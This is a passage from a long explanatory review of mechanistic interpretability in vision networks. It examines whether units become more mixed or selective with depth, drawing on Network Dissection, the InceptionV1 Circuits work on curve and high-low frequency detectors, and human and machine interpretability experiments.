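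The experiment shows that the network's decisions depend on small groups of units, and that the most important units in the ski resort example have labels that make sense. It gives less support to the claim that the snow unit represents only snow. The researchers measured the loss in scene recognition, and removing a unit that responded to both snow and white tablecloths, for example, could reduce recognition of ski resorts just as much. Freiesleben concludes that single units often respond only weakly to the concepts they supposedly represent and do not share those concepts' functional role. The experiment also covered only one layer, so it can't show whether units near the input are used similarly.

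### How far the result reaches

The position is best supported for object classes. Four architectures have more object detectors in their higher layers. In AlexNet the number rises even though the final layer is narrower, and in VGG-16 it rises between two layers of equal width. The matches are also unlikely to be due to chance from testing many concepts, since random mixtures of conv5 units match far fewer of them. The later layers of these classifiers are therefore the best place to look for units that correspond to an everyday word like "car" or "bed".

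All of these classifiers are from 2012 to 2016, and the result may depend on the task as well as on depth. Bau and colleagues also dissected a generative adversarial network that produces images of kitchens from random numbers through 15 convolutional layers. The number of matched concepts peaks at layer5, where 19 units match objects and 41 match parts, and declines towards the output. Object units plausibly appear at different depths in the two kinds of network because the last layers of a generator have to produce pixels, while those of a classifier have to produce categories.

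*Network Bending* describes how researchers have since adapted the approach to image generators and later to music generation. Methods for labelling units now also apply to more than convolutional channels. The framework in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) covers any single number that a network computes from its input, including activations along directions that combine many neurons and activations of sparse autoencoder features. However, the layer-by-layer counts still come from a handful of older classifiers.

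### Units that match more than one concept

The counts for early layers also depend on how well Broden's labels suit each layer, since human raters accepted fewer labels in conv1 than in conv5. Even with a complete set of concepts, the method would be a limited measure of selectivity because it keeps only the best label for each unit.

Suppose the invented lamp unit, whose mask covers 500,000 pixels, loses half of its overlap with lamps and starts responding to waterfalls as well. It now shares 50,000 pixels with lamps and 45,000 with waterfalls, and each concept covers 400,000 pixels in the dataset. Its IoU is 50,000 / 850,000 = 0.059 for lamps and 45,000 / 855,000 = 0.053 for waterfalls. Both scores pass the threshold, but the method records "lamp" and counts the unit as a detector, just as it did before the unit responded to waterfalls.

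IoU does penalise mixing somewhat, since the lamp score fell from 0.125 to 0.059. A unit that started at 0.07 would have dropped below the pass mark. Weak mixed units therefore drop out of the count, while strong ones stay in. If units in later layers have higher scores, more mixed units can pass there, so the count can rise whether selectivity rises, falls or stays the same.

The dissected networks contain possible examples. Bau and colleagues note that unit 225 in GoogLeNet's mixed4e responds to both horses and dogs, and that unit 759 in the same layer responds to both jets and white ellipsoids. They describe these as generalisations of a concept, which is reasonable because horses and dogs are both four-legged animals and a jet's fuselage is roughly a white ellipsoid. Unit 759 is nevertheless one of the two best airplane detectors in the network by IoU (0.144), and its label does not reflect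 its response to ellipsoids.

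## InceptionV1: well-defined early detectors and mixed later units

The evidence for cleaner early layers comes largely from manual study of InceptionV1, the network that contains units 225 and 759. In 2020 and 2021, Chris Olah's team at OpenAI and several collaborators published the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill. They wanted to explain the network one unit at a time, and they began near the input because interpreting a unit's weights requires knowing what the units below it detect. They sorted most of the early units into families of recognisable detectors, but found more units in later layers that responded to unrelated things.

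### The first 1,056 units

For each unit in the first five layers, the team looked at feature visualizations, dataset images, the weights from the layer below, and how the next layer uses the unit's output.

| Layer | Units | Theoretical receptive field (pixels) | Main kinds of detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 7 | Edges (Gabor filters), colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 11 | Edges with either side darker, colour contrast |
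| conv2d2 | 192 | 19 | Lines, tiny curves, corners, simple textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | 59 | Curves, small circles, eyes, changes in fineness of detail |
| mixed3b | 480 | 91 | Object boundaries, complex curved shapes, fur, early heads |

A Gabor filter is a small striped pattern of weights that responds to an edge at one angle, in one position, with the dark side facing one way. According to a newsletter summary, Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, 85% of the 64 filters in conv2d0 (about 54) detect either such edges or colour contrast. Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite weights. When an edge gives one filter a negative total, which the network replaces with zero, the other filter gets a positive total and detects the edge.

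Complex Gabor units in conv2d1 add up the outputs of these pairs and of other Gabor filters at similar angles. They respond to an edge at their preferred angle whichever side is darker, and they are less sensitive to its exact position. The team treats the two light-dark arrangements as versions of one feature, as it does for units that detect dogs' heads facing either way. By a strict measure, though, this might count as a loss of selectivity, since the unit fires on two patterns that are opposites pixel by pixel.

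In conv2d2, about a quarter of the units (roughly 48) respond more strongly to a single long line than to a striped pattern. Others detect tiny curves and corners, and one detects a very small circle. These units also fire moderately on incomplete versions of their pattern, so a line detector responds somewhat to a small curve that touches the line.

The variety increases sharply in mixed3a, which has detectors for curves, small circles, eyes and triangles. One unit detects the absence of colour. Almost all of its large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so any colour in the window suppresses it.

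Boundary detectors, which can look like edge detectors at first, appear in mixed3b. They combine several signs that one object has ended and another has begun, including edges, changes of colour and the ends of lines. The same layer has units for spirals, S-shapes, partings in fur and crude versions of heads. The team's descriptions sometimes differ from those of Network Dissection, which matches some of these units to whole objects that a layer this early is unlikely to detect.

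The team sorted the units into families by judgement and describes these families as ad hoc. It suspects that some reflect real groupings in the network but regards many others as just convenient categories.

### High-low frequency detectors

Fifteen units in mixed3a respond to fine detail on one side of their window and a smooth or blurred area on the other, which the team had not expected to find. The top images for unit 136 include the mesh of a microphone and the head feathers of a hummingbird, but also the text of a watermark and the place where an MP3 player's brushed-metal body meets its shiny screen. The unit therefore responds to the change in detail even where no object ends.

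*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a test using artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. The researchers varied the angle of the dividing line and the difference between the two patterns. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and together the family covered the full circle.

Breaking the weights from conv2d2 down into a few shared patterns revealed two groups of units, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. Every high-low frequency detector receives input from both groups. Fine textures excite it and coarse ones inhibit it on one side of its window, and these effects are reversed on the other side. In the next layer, eight of the 20 units with the strongest connections to these detectors help to find boundaries.

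Similar detectors exist in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. Entezari and Bair (2019) had already found related units in AlexNet by testing it with simple shapes that neuroscientists had used to study blur in the visual cortex of macaques. These units were in the early-to-middle stages and were selective for boundaries between sharp and blurred regions.

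These units have a clear trigger but no everyday name, so human raters could easily judge them incoherent.

### Ten curve detectors

The best-studied units in the network are ten curve detectors in mixed3b, each tuned to a different orientation. Researchers argued that curves cause these units to fire, that the units respond to curves of many sizes and colours, and that together they cover every orientation. They also argued that the units have no important second trigger, which is the claim most relevant to selectivity.

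Olah and colleagues put the radius of the preferred curves at around 60 pixels. The unit's theoretical receptive field is 91 pixels wide, enough to contain roughly a quarter of a circle that size.

Feature visualization produced curves every time, even when the team rewarded differences between the images. The same reward had revealed the fur-texture unit in mixed4a, so it can expose a trigger that a single image would miss. But it searches only for patterns that excite a unit very strongly, so it could miss a weaker second trigger.

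#### Photographs across the whole range of responses

To look for weaker triggers of unit 379, one of the ten, the team sampled photographs at every level of its response, including the negative values that the network would normally replace with zero.

| Response of unit 379 | What the photographs tend to show |
|---|---|
| Strong | Curves close to the preferred shape and orientation |
| Weak | Curves that are too flat, slightly off the preferred orientation or otherwise flawed |
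| Near zero | Straight lines or no arcs, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

The response falls gradually as the curve becomes a poorer match, as expected of a unit with one trigger. For a unit like the cat-and-car unit, a second kind of picture would appear somewhere in the range of responses.

Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, then sorted more than 800 of these images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the unit. He labelled them as curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation or unrelated images. The labels matched the responses well, and the strongest responses came almost entirely from curves.

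However, unit 379 fires in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Counting every firing equally would give most of the weight to responses that barely affect the next layer. The team therefore weighted each activation level $x$ by its size as well as its probability $p(x)$, for a contribution of $x\,p(x)$. For example, if a unit outputs 1 at 90 positions and 30 at three others, the three strong responses make up only 3% of the firings but half of the total output.

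On this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of unit 379's output, which is surprisingly low for the network's best example of a pure unit. The team attributes the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. To support this, it visualized which units in the layer below had driven the response to a given photograph. The visualizations revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed in many images labelled as unrelated.

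The explanation is plausible, since faint curves are easy to overlook after looking at hundreds of pictures. But the visualizations are weak evidence for it, because they show the inputs that drove the unit, and many of those come from earlier curve detectors. A visualization may therefore look curved even if the photograph contains no curve. Someone who had never seen the unit's responses could settle the question by relabelling the same images and spending more time on each.

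#### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

The team also rotated photographs that activated one detector. The detector's response followed a bell-shaped curve around its preferred orientation, and as the response weakened, the detector for the next orientation began to fire.

Photographs contain few clean curves and no labels for radius or angle, so the researchers drew their own curves. Some of these drawings activated a detector up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The detectors accepted a wide range of radii and responded whether or not the shapes were filled or coloured. They also responded partially to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations, which makes sense because a straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius.

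Many other shapes contain an edge at the right angle, so a unit could pass these tests without being specific to curves. To check this, the team drew corners and gradually rounded them. A corner produced some response when one of its sides lay along the unit's preferred curve, and the response grew as the corner became rounder. The units are therefore tuned to curves but also respond to some other shapes.

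The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in angle or curvature sometimes shifted the response by several standard deviations. A unit can therefore respond to only one kind of feature and still detect it unreliably.

#### Reading the weights and writing new ones

Tests with images cannot rule out a trigger that the images don't contain. The weights are more complete evidence, because everything that can drive a unit has to pass through them. Olah and colleagues looked at the 5 by 5 grid of weights from an early curve detector in mixed3a to a full curve detector in mixed3b. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights trace out the curve itself. The later unit thus responds to short pieces of curve with the right orientation at each point along the arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it along the same path.

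The researchers saw no sign of a second trigger in these weights, but they could not explain many of the smaller ones. Many small weights can add up to a substantial response, so a weak second trigger is still possible. The analysis also merges two successive sets of weights into one and ignores the step between them that replaces negative values with zero.

The most demanding test was to build curve detectors from scratch. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, describe an artificial network whose weights follow the algorithm they had read from InceptionV1. A small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers (Olah, 2020, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*). The artificial detectors responded to drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations much as the natural ones did.

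This is strong evidence that the researchers understood the main mechanism. The artificial version was worse at ignoring colours and textures, so the natural units must do something more, possibly using some of the unexplained small weights.

#### How the curve family changes with depth

Curve detectors appear in four consecutive layers and become more selective across the first three. In conv2d2, they also respond weakly to curves rotated 180 degrees from their preferred orientation. These responses, which the team calls echoes, are still present in mixed3a but not in mixed3b.

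Curve detectors become harder to define in the fourth layer, mixed4a. Unit 406 prefers curves that face upwards but also responds to curves at two other angles, which makes it look mixed. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so it is a fairly clean detector of tilted circular rims, though an impure detector of curves.

Even in the family with the best evidence for clean early units, the cleanest units are in the network's fifth layer. The evidence fits a rise in selectivity over the first few layers followed by more mixing later, not a steady decline from the input.

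### Mixed units in later layers

Notes published with *Feature Visualization* in 2017 describe each layer from mixed3a to mixed5b. Units that react to several unrelated concepts are first mentioned in the notes on mixed4d, the ninth of the twelve named layers. In mixed4e, many units either distinguish particular animal species or react to several concepts. By mixed5b, the optimised images are mostly "nonsensical collages", and the units no longer seem to correspond to particularly meaningful ideas.

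The notes don't describe a steady decline, however. The images for mixed5a are hard to interpret, but its units often have quite specific targets, such as candles, brass instruments and traffic lights. The assessment of mixed5b is also more negative than other evidence suggests, since Bau and colleagues found three of GoogLeNet's ten best object matches in that layer. An optimised image may be confusing because the method works poorly for that unit, even if the unit has a clear trigger.

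The mixed units in mixed4e also differ in how closely their triggers are related. One responds to satellite dishes and sombreros, which have a similar shape, and another to turtle shells and fretted instruments. Unit 55, which responds to cats' faces, car fronts and cats' legs, remains the clearest case of a mixed unit. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) adds an example from mixed5a, where unit 233 seems to respond to dogs' noses and metal poles, and perhaps to boats.

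Mixed units make a network much harder to explain through its weights. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the weight between them covers 25 possible connections between meanings. Nobody can tell from the weight alone which of the 25 matter.

#### From a car detector to dog detectors

The unit in mixed4c that detects car windows above wheels shows how mixing can begin. It appears to be a pure car detector, but Olah and colleagues found no pure car detector in the next layer. Instead, the car signal went into several units that mainly detect other things, particularly dogs.

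The pure car detector in mixed4c supports the explanation that, at least in this circuit, the network separated cars from dogs and then combined them again in a unit that responds to both. The other possible explanation for such a unit is that the network never separated the two, perhaps because they share low-level features such as shiny round shapes.

Olah and colleagues take the mixing of cars and dogs as an example of superposition, which frees units for other tasks. In a layer with $n$ units, only $n$ directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$, so the layer can represent many extra features. Cars and dogs are well suited to sharing units because they seldom appear together, so later layers can usually distinguish them.

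The researchers chose this single circuit because it was striking. Their reading of the weights shows where the car signal goes, but not how often later layers fail to separate the two, or how many other pure units in mixed4c are spread across later units in the same way.

#### Why mixing might increase with depth

Superposition also suggests why mixed units would be more common in later layers. If two features share a unit, occur independently, and are each present 30% of the time, then each will face interference from the other in 30% of its appearances. If each is present only 1% of the time, that falls to 1%. Edges appear in almost every photograph, while floppy ears are rare, so the features that later layers detect can share a unit with less interference.

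*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes an experiment that varied how rare the features were. A small network with 40 units had to compute the absolute values of 100 numbers, some more important than others. When the numbers were always non-zero, each unit responded to only one. When each number was non-zero 10% of the time, a few units became slightly mixed, and at 0.1%, all were highly mixed.

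The experiment shows that the rarity of features alone can produce mixed units. Applying this result to InceptionV1 takes more guesswork, because rarity isn't the only thing that changes with depth. The last layer has 16 times as many units as the first, which should reduce the need for features to share units, but it may also have many more features to represent. Nobody in this line of work had measured how many features each layer holds or how rare they are.

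#### Later units with a clear trigger

Later layers also have units that seem well defined, such as one that detects dogs' heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues traced its two pathways through three layers, where the pathways inhibit each other before joining. They respond only when parts such as the eyes, fur and snout are in the right places, which makes them more selective than a unit that responds to any jumble of these parts. For example, the units that detect a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side.

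Olah reports that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. The unit's role therefore matches its description, although the test can't exclude a second role. Both early and late layers contain selective units, so any effect of depth must be on the proportion of units that are selective.

### Exceptions in the early layers

Units in InceptionV1 do not simply become more mixed with every layer, because the first layer, conv2d0, is not the cleanest. The team calls its features "messy" because many are imperfect versions of Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors. Other networks have cleaner first layers.

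The team suspects that the first layer is messy because of how the network was trained. The signal that adjusts the weights starts at the output and passes back through every layer, and it can weaken on the way. InceptionV1 predates the widespread use of batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser, which make deep networks easier to train, so its first layer may have received too weak a signal to form sharp filters. The team admits it can't be sure, but if it is right, the messiness reflects how people trained networks in 2014 and is weak evidence about early layers in general.

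At least one unit in the second layer looks mixed. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, examined unit 44 in conv2d1, which the Circuits team could not place in any family. It seems to respond to brightness changes in various directions, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. These triggers are much simpler than cats and cars, and a person looking at patches 11 pixels wide could easily miss that they are unrelated.

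The most serious exception is mixed3b, where many units have no simple description in terms of shapes or textures and are not yet specific to an object either. Some seem to be early steps toward detecting a part of an animal's body but still respond to many other things. The team did not say how many units lack a simple description, but mixed3b contains 45% of the 1,056 early units, so they could make up a sizeable share of them.

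Even the curve family includes a few units that respond to curves in two very different orientations. These double curve detectors, in mixed3b, partly fill the gaps between the orientations that the ten curve detectors cover. The Circuits team suspected that the double curve detectors were polysemantic. Gorton later found support for this in unit 359, using a sparse autoencoder that also recovered curve detectors for some of the missing orientations.

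### How many units are mixed

The Circuits team published no layer-by-layer count of polysemantic units. *Toy Models of Superposition* states that the fraction of polysemantic units in InceptionV1 increases with depth, but gives no figures. In his 2020 talk, Olah listed the prevalence of such units as an open question and asked whether they could be detected without inspecting each unit by eye.

The closest thing to a comparison between layers is the team's estimate, in the same talk, that it understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 units "quite well" and had covered about 80% of early vision. If early vision means the first 1,056 units, the team understood about 845 of those and roughly 2,150 in the rest of the network. The seven later layers have 4,752 units, so the team understood at most 45% of them. The talk's larger total apparently includes units inside the modules, and by that count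 the team understood about 24% of the units outside early vision.

The gap between 80% and 45% is large, but much of it may come from differences in how closely the team studied the units. The team started with early vision because it has fewer units and only a few layers of weights to trace. Even there, the team wrote whole articles about some units and gave many others only a few minutes. Studying the ten curve detectors took months. A unit that received a few minutes might have a second trigger that nobody noticed, and a later unit that looked incomprehensible might have turned out to be simple with more study, as the high-low frequency detectors did.

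The team's best evidence therefore shows only that some individual early units have a single, well-understood trigger and that some later ones do not. Early families such as curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors also recur in other architectures, although Olah and colleagues call their evidence for this anecdotal. To measure how the proportion of mixed units changes with depth, researchers would need to sample units randomly from each layer and put the same amount of work into each one.

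*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, a later study, automatically scored units in a different network, ResNet-50, by multiplying three quantities: how well a unit's top images split into clusters, how well the clusters match labelled categories, and how different the clusters' meanings are according to CLIP, a model that links images to text. Later layers scored substantially higher, as the Circuits team would have predicted. But a unit like conv2d1's unit 44, which mixes brightness gradients with colour contrast, could score low because neither trigger corresponds to a labelled category. Some of the measured rise may therefore occur because the categories fit later layers better.

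## Tests with people: depth as a weak predictor of interpretability

People can show that they understand a unit by predicting which pictures will activate it, without having to name what it detects. This makes prediction a fairer way to compare layers than asking crowds to name units, which puts early units at a disadvantage. Prediction experiments are the main evidence for the third position, that a unit's layer predicts little about how easily people can understand it.

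### The two-choice task

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task to measure how much feature visualizations help people understand InceptionV1. On one side of the screen, a participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate a unit, and on the other side, nine that activate it least. Between them are two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range. The participant picks the one they think activates the unit more strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

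Participants chose correctly in 92% of trials when the references were photographs and in 82% when they were feature visualizations. Accuracy was fairly high in most layers, for both low-level and high-level patterns. Participants did only slightly better on units that researchers had picked as easy to interpret than on random units, and the difference was not statistically significant. The units that researchers choose to display may be fairly typical, or the task may be so easy that participants score near the maximum on both clear and less clear units.

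In this task, a unit's response to an image is the average over its activation map. An early edge detector therefore responds most to images full of edges at the angle it detects, such as a photograph of window blinds. Participants can see the pattern at a glance, even though the unit's receptive field is only a few pixels wide.

### Nine networks, layer by layer

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the task to find out whether larger networks and training sets make units easier to interpret. They tested 767 units from nine networks, about 85 per network. Crowd workers gave more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed checks for attention and reliability. About 30 people judged each unit.

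The researchers chose a layer at random and then a unit within it. Sampling units directly would have drawn mostly from late layers, which are wider. They left out the first convolutional layer because anyone can inspect its filters directly. In GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), they sampled only from the ends of the inception modules, the earliest of which is mixed3a. The experiment therefore does not cover GoogLeNet's first three layers, whose edge and line detectors are central to the claim that early layers are cleaner.

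With photographs as references, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time. To test for an effect of depth, the researchers averaged the unit scores in each layer and computed the rank correlation between these averages and the layers' positions. A correlation of 1 would mean that each layer's average is higher than the previous layer's, and 0 would mean no consistent trend.

| Network | Type | Rank correlation with depth | Significant |
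|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Convolutional | 0.28 | No |
| DenseNet-201 | Convolutional | 0.17 | No |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 0.16 | No |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 0.09 | No |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | −0.09 | No |
| WideResNet-50 | Convolutional | −0.16 | No |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 0.39 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 0.26 | No |
| CLIP ViT-B | Transformer | 0.64 | Yes (p < 0.001) |

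In the six convolutional networks without CLIP training, the correlation between a layer's relative position and its interpretability averages 0.08, and it is negative in two of them. The strongest trend is in a transformer, which divides the image into patches and has no sliding filters in its main layers. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that a layer's relative position does not predict interpretability well.

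However, the experiment could easily have missed a modest trend. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) later reused 80 of the ResNet-50 units in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. These units came from 43 layers, or about two per layer. In the pilot for the 2023 experiment, scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so an average over two units would typically differ from the layer's true average by around 10 points. Errors of that size bring a measured correlation closer to zero.

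The GoogLeNet result is even weaker. The network has nine inception modules, and a correlation across nine data points must reach about 0.7 to be significant. Even if the researchers counted each module's four parallel branches as separate layers, the threshold would be about 0.33, above the measured 0.28. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against a trend in GoogLeNet, the network that the Circuits team studied.

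### Pretraining on a larger dataset

The two networks with a significant trend were trained on 400 million captioned images, far more than ImageNet contains. The same architectures trained only on ImageNet had much smaller correlations: 0.16 versus 0.39 for ResNet-50, and 0.26 versus 0.64 for ViT-B. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets might make later layers easier to interpret and early ones harder.

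A steeper trend could come entirely from improvement in the later layers, so it doesn't by itself show that the early ones got worse. But most differences between the networks' overall averages were too small to be significant, which fits the idea that losses in early layers offset gains in later ones. The cause may also be CLIP's use of captions instead of category labels, rather than the size of its dataset. Training on captions might lead later units to represent things that people have words for. Training the same network on the same number of images with category labels would separate these explanations.

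### Less extreme images

The standard task uses only the most extreme images. To build 20 trials for a unit, the researchers took the strongly activating references from its top 180 images and the strongly activating query images from the next 20, all within the top 0.02% of ImageNet's training images.

The researchers then repeated the test on ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 with the same references but less extreme query images, taken from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of the unit's responses. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, which corresponds to an image ranked around 13,000th, and continued to fall at the lower percentiles. With feature visualizations as references, accuracy was already close to chance at the 99th percentile. Units that scored well on the easy version did not necessarily score well on the harder ones.

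Accuracy may drop because many units have a second trigger that produces weaker responses and so never appears among the references. Zimmermann and colleagues argued against this because the distribution of responses has a single peak and tapers off smoothly. That isn't strong evidence, since two triggers whose responses overlap in strength could produce the same distribution. However, the drop in accuracy doesn't show that a second trigger exists. A unit with one trigger responds weakly to flawed examples of it, which are harder to recognise, as the photographs for curve detector 379 showed.

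### How mixed units can score well

A unit can score high without being monosemantic, because the references can show several patterns. Suppose a unit responds to five unrelated things, each making up a fifth of its top images. If the nine references are random draws from these images, the chance that none of them shows the same thing as the query is $0.8^9$, or about 13%. A participant who finds the match whenever there is one, and guesses otherwise, would be right 93% of the time.

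Real participants would probably do worse. Colin and colleagues expect a mixed set of reference images to make the task more ambiguous and so lower accuracy. The size of the drop should depend on how recognisable the patterns are. A set of cats' faces and car fronts looks mixed, but people can easily see that a new photograph of a cat belongs with it. A unit that responds to one subtle texture could therefore score lower than InceptionV1's cat-and-car unit.

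If units in later layers respond to more things, but each of those things is easier to recognise, the two effects could cancel out and leave the scores flat across layers. A weak correlation with depth is therefore not evidence that mixing is equally common in every layer. For this reason, some researchers have built indices of polysemanticity to measure mixing directly. In the 2023 experiment, units that responded to fewer images, and so seemed more selective, were not reliably easier to interpret, which is a more direct reason not to treat the scores as a measure of selectivity.

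Participants can also succeed by elimination. If all the least activating references show corn, and one of the two query images does too, the other is probably correct, whatever the unit detects. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested for this by replacing the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which carry little information about what it detects. Guessing would have given a score of 50%, but participants scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

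The new baselines reverse the order of the two networks. ResNet-50 scored 83% in the original experiment and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own. If the baseline also varies between layers of the same network, elimination could hide a real depth trend or create a false one.

### Replacing people with similarity measures

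Testing every unit in GoogLeNet with people would cost about $25,000, according to the 2023 study's estimate. A program can do the same task if it can determine which query image looks more like the references.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tried this with LPIPS, a measure that compares two images by their activations in a trained network such as AlexNet. For each query image, their program found the most similar of the nine strongly activating references, then chose the query with the closer match. They then checked, in four layers of ResNet-50, how well these choices agreed with those of the human participants.

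Agreement was best in the two earlier layers, where it reached 0.71 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). One likely reason is that LPIPS is better at comparing visual structure than meaning. Two photographs of different dogs in different poses may share little visual structure, although a person immediately sees that both show dogs. A comparison of layers based on LPIPS could therefore underrate later units. Klindt and colleagues limited the rest of their ResNet-50 analysis to the first of the four layers.

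A year later, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used a newer measure called DreamSim, which its developers had adjusted to match people's judgements of similarity. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating references, $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two query images, and $s(q,E)$ the average similarity between a query and a set of references. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

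$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,(s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-)) - (s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-))\,\big]\Big)$$

The first pair of terms measures how much better the correct image fits the strongly activating set than the weakly activating one. The second pair does the same for the wrong image. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between the two pairs into a probability, which is above 0.5 when the correct image fits better. The constant $\alpha$ sets how far a given difference moves the probability from 0.5, and the researchers fitted it to human scores for 5% of the units. A unit's machine interpretability score is the average probability over 20 trials.

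These scores correlated at 0.80 with the human scores for individual units. The human scores are noisy, so even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82. Scores based on LPIPS reached about 0.5. The program also predicted results for units that nobody had tested. The researchers selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. A new set of 236 participants found the first group easier than random units and the second group harder.

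The machine score is thus a good substitute for the human task, but it has the same weaknesses. A mixed unit can still score well, since the score rises with similarity to the references even if they show several things. Elimination can also raise the score, because it includes similarity to the weakly activating set. The correlation of 0.80 pools units from different layers, so DreamSim could be more accurate at some depths than at others.

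### Depth across 835 networks

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel applied the score to more than 70 million units in 835 networks, leaving out the first and last layers of each. With this much data, they found that the score clearly tended to increase with depth. They divided the layers into 30 groups by relative position, and the rank correlation between a group's average score and its depth was 0.85 for convolutional and linear layers, which they analysed together.

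Average scores start high, fall over the first fifth of the network, then rise steadily until they drop again in the last tenth. The initial fall fits the view that the earliest detectors are unusually clean, and the long rise fits with nameable detectors becoming more common. The final drop recalls the Circuits team's difficulty with mixed5b, although the machine score can't show whether mixing is the cause.

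Many of the 835 networks are transformers, so the main figure doesn't describe convolutional networks alone. The closest substitute is the correlation of 0.77 for batch normalisation layers, which rescale a layer's responses and occur mostly in convolutional networks.

These results are compatible with those of the human experiment, although the numbers look very different. Averaging thousands of units removes the differences between individual units and leaves only the effect of depth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group averages have a standard deviation of 0.02 and that units at the same depth have a standard deviation of 0.10. A correlation of 0.85 between depth and the group averages would then fall to about 0.17 for individual units. The human experiment had roughly two units for each ResNet-50 layer, and for averages of two units the correlation would be 0.23.

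Depth can therefore have a consistent effect on the average score and still predict a particular unit's score poorly. The average scores at different depths span only about a tenth of the scale. Someone choosing a unit to study would learn much more from its own score than from its layer.

Layer width may explain part of the trend. Wider layers also scored higher, as the superposition hypothesis would predict, and later layers in convolutional networks are usually wider. The researchers note that depth could instead explain the effect of width. They could separate the two by training versions of one network whose layers all have the same width.

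GoogLeNet had the highest average score of all 835 networks. The networks differed mostly in how many of their units scored near chance, so GoogLeNet probably has unusually few such units. This makes it convenient to study by hand, but unrepresentative for estimating how common uninterpretable units are at each depth.

### Changes during training

The effect of depth also depends on how long a network has trained. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs, or complete passes through ImageNet, and scored the interpretability of its units after each epoch. The untrained network scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. The average score rose to about 0.93 after the first epoch, then declined over the rest of training as the network became more accurate.

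Later layers accounted for most of the early rise in interpretability, and the earliest layers did not improve in that epoch. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to understand. If so, a unit in a late layer may score high because it detects something as simple as the colour blue.

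### Newer experiments with people

Colin and colleagues tested whether people find it easier to interpret single units or learned directions, which combine the activations of many units. Across three experiments, 481 people gave 16,835 responses about two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Participants found the learned directions easier to interpret, and the advantage grew in deeper layers.

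The growing advantage of learned directions over single units fits the view that later units are more mixed, since directions should help most where single units combine unrelated patterns. But the advantage could also grow because later directions are easier to recognise, even if later units are no harder to interpret than earlier ones. Distinguishing these explanations requires looking at the scores for single units and directions separately, not just the gap between them.

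The main experiments in the 2026 study by Colin and colleagues examined only the final representations of six vision transformers (two supervised ViTs, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP), so they cannot extend the comparison between layers, and they included no convolutional networks. The study also replaced the two-choice task with one in which participants either clicked where they expected a feature to appear in a new image or described the feature in words, so they could not succeed by elimination.

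Its results make it less likely that large-scale pretraining improves the last layers in general. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the supervised ViT-B scored 86 and the CLIP model of the same size scored 79.7. The other three models with large-scale pretraining also scored below the supervised ViT-B. These scores are for sparse autoencoder features instead of single units, so they don't directly contradict the 2023 result.

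## How the measure of selectivity changes the depth trend

The experiments with people measured how easily someone can predict a unit's response, and a mixed unit's response can be easy to predict. Measures designed to capture selectivity itself also give conflicting trends, sometimes within the same network. In VGG-M, a classifier with five convolutional layers, the share of colour-selective units halves from the first of those layers to the last, while the share of units selective for object classes rises from zero to more than half.

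Researchers have not agreed on a formula for selectivity that would settle which trend is right. Dravid and colleagues do not treat "monosemantic" and "polysemantic" as formally defined terms, because nobody can directly observe a real network's underlying features. Researchers instead use substitute measures, which differ in what a unit has to be selective for and in how many of its responses they include.

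### Three measures based on class labels

Every ImageNet picture has a category label, so the easiest way to score a unit is to compare its responses with those labels. Three such scores matter most here.

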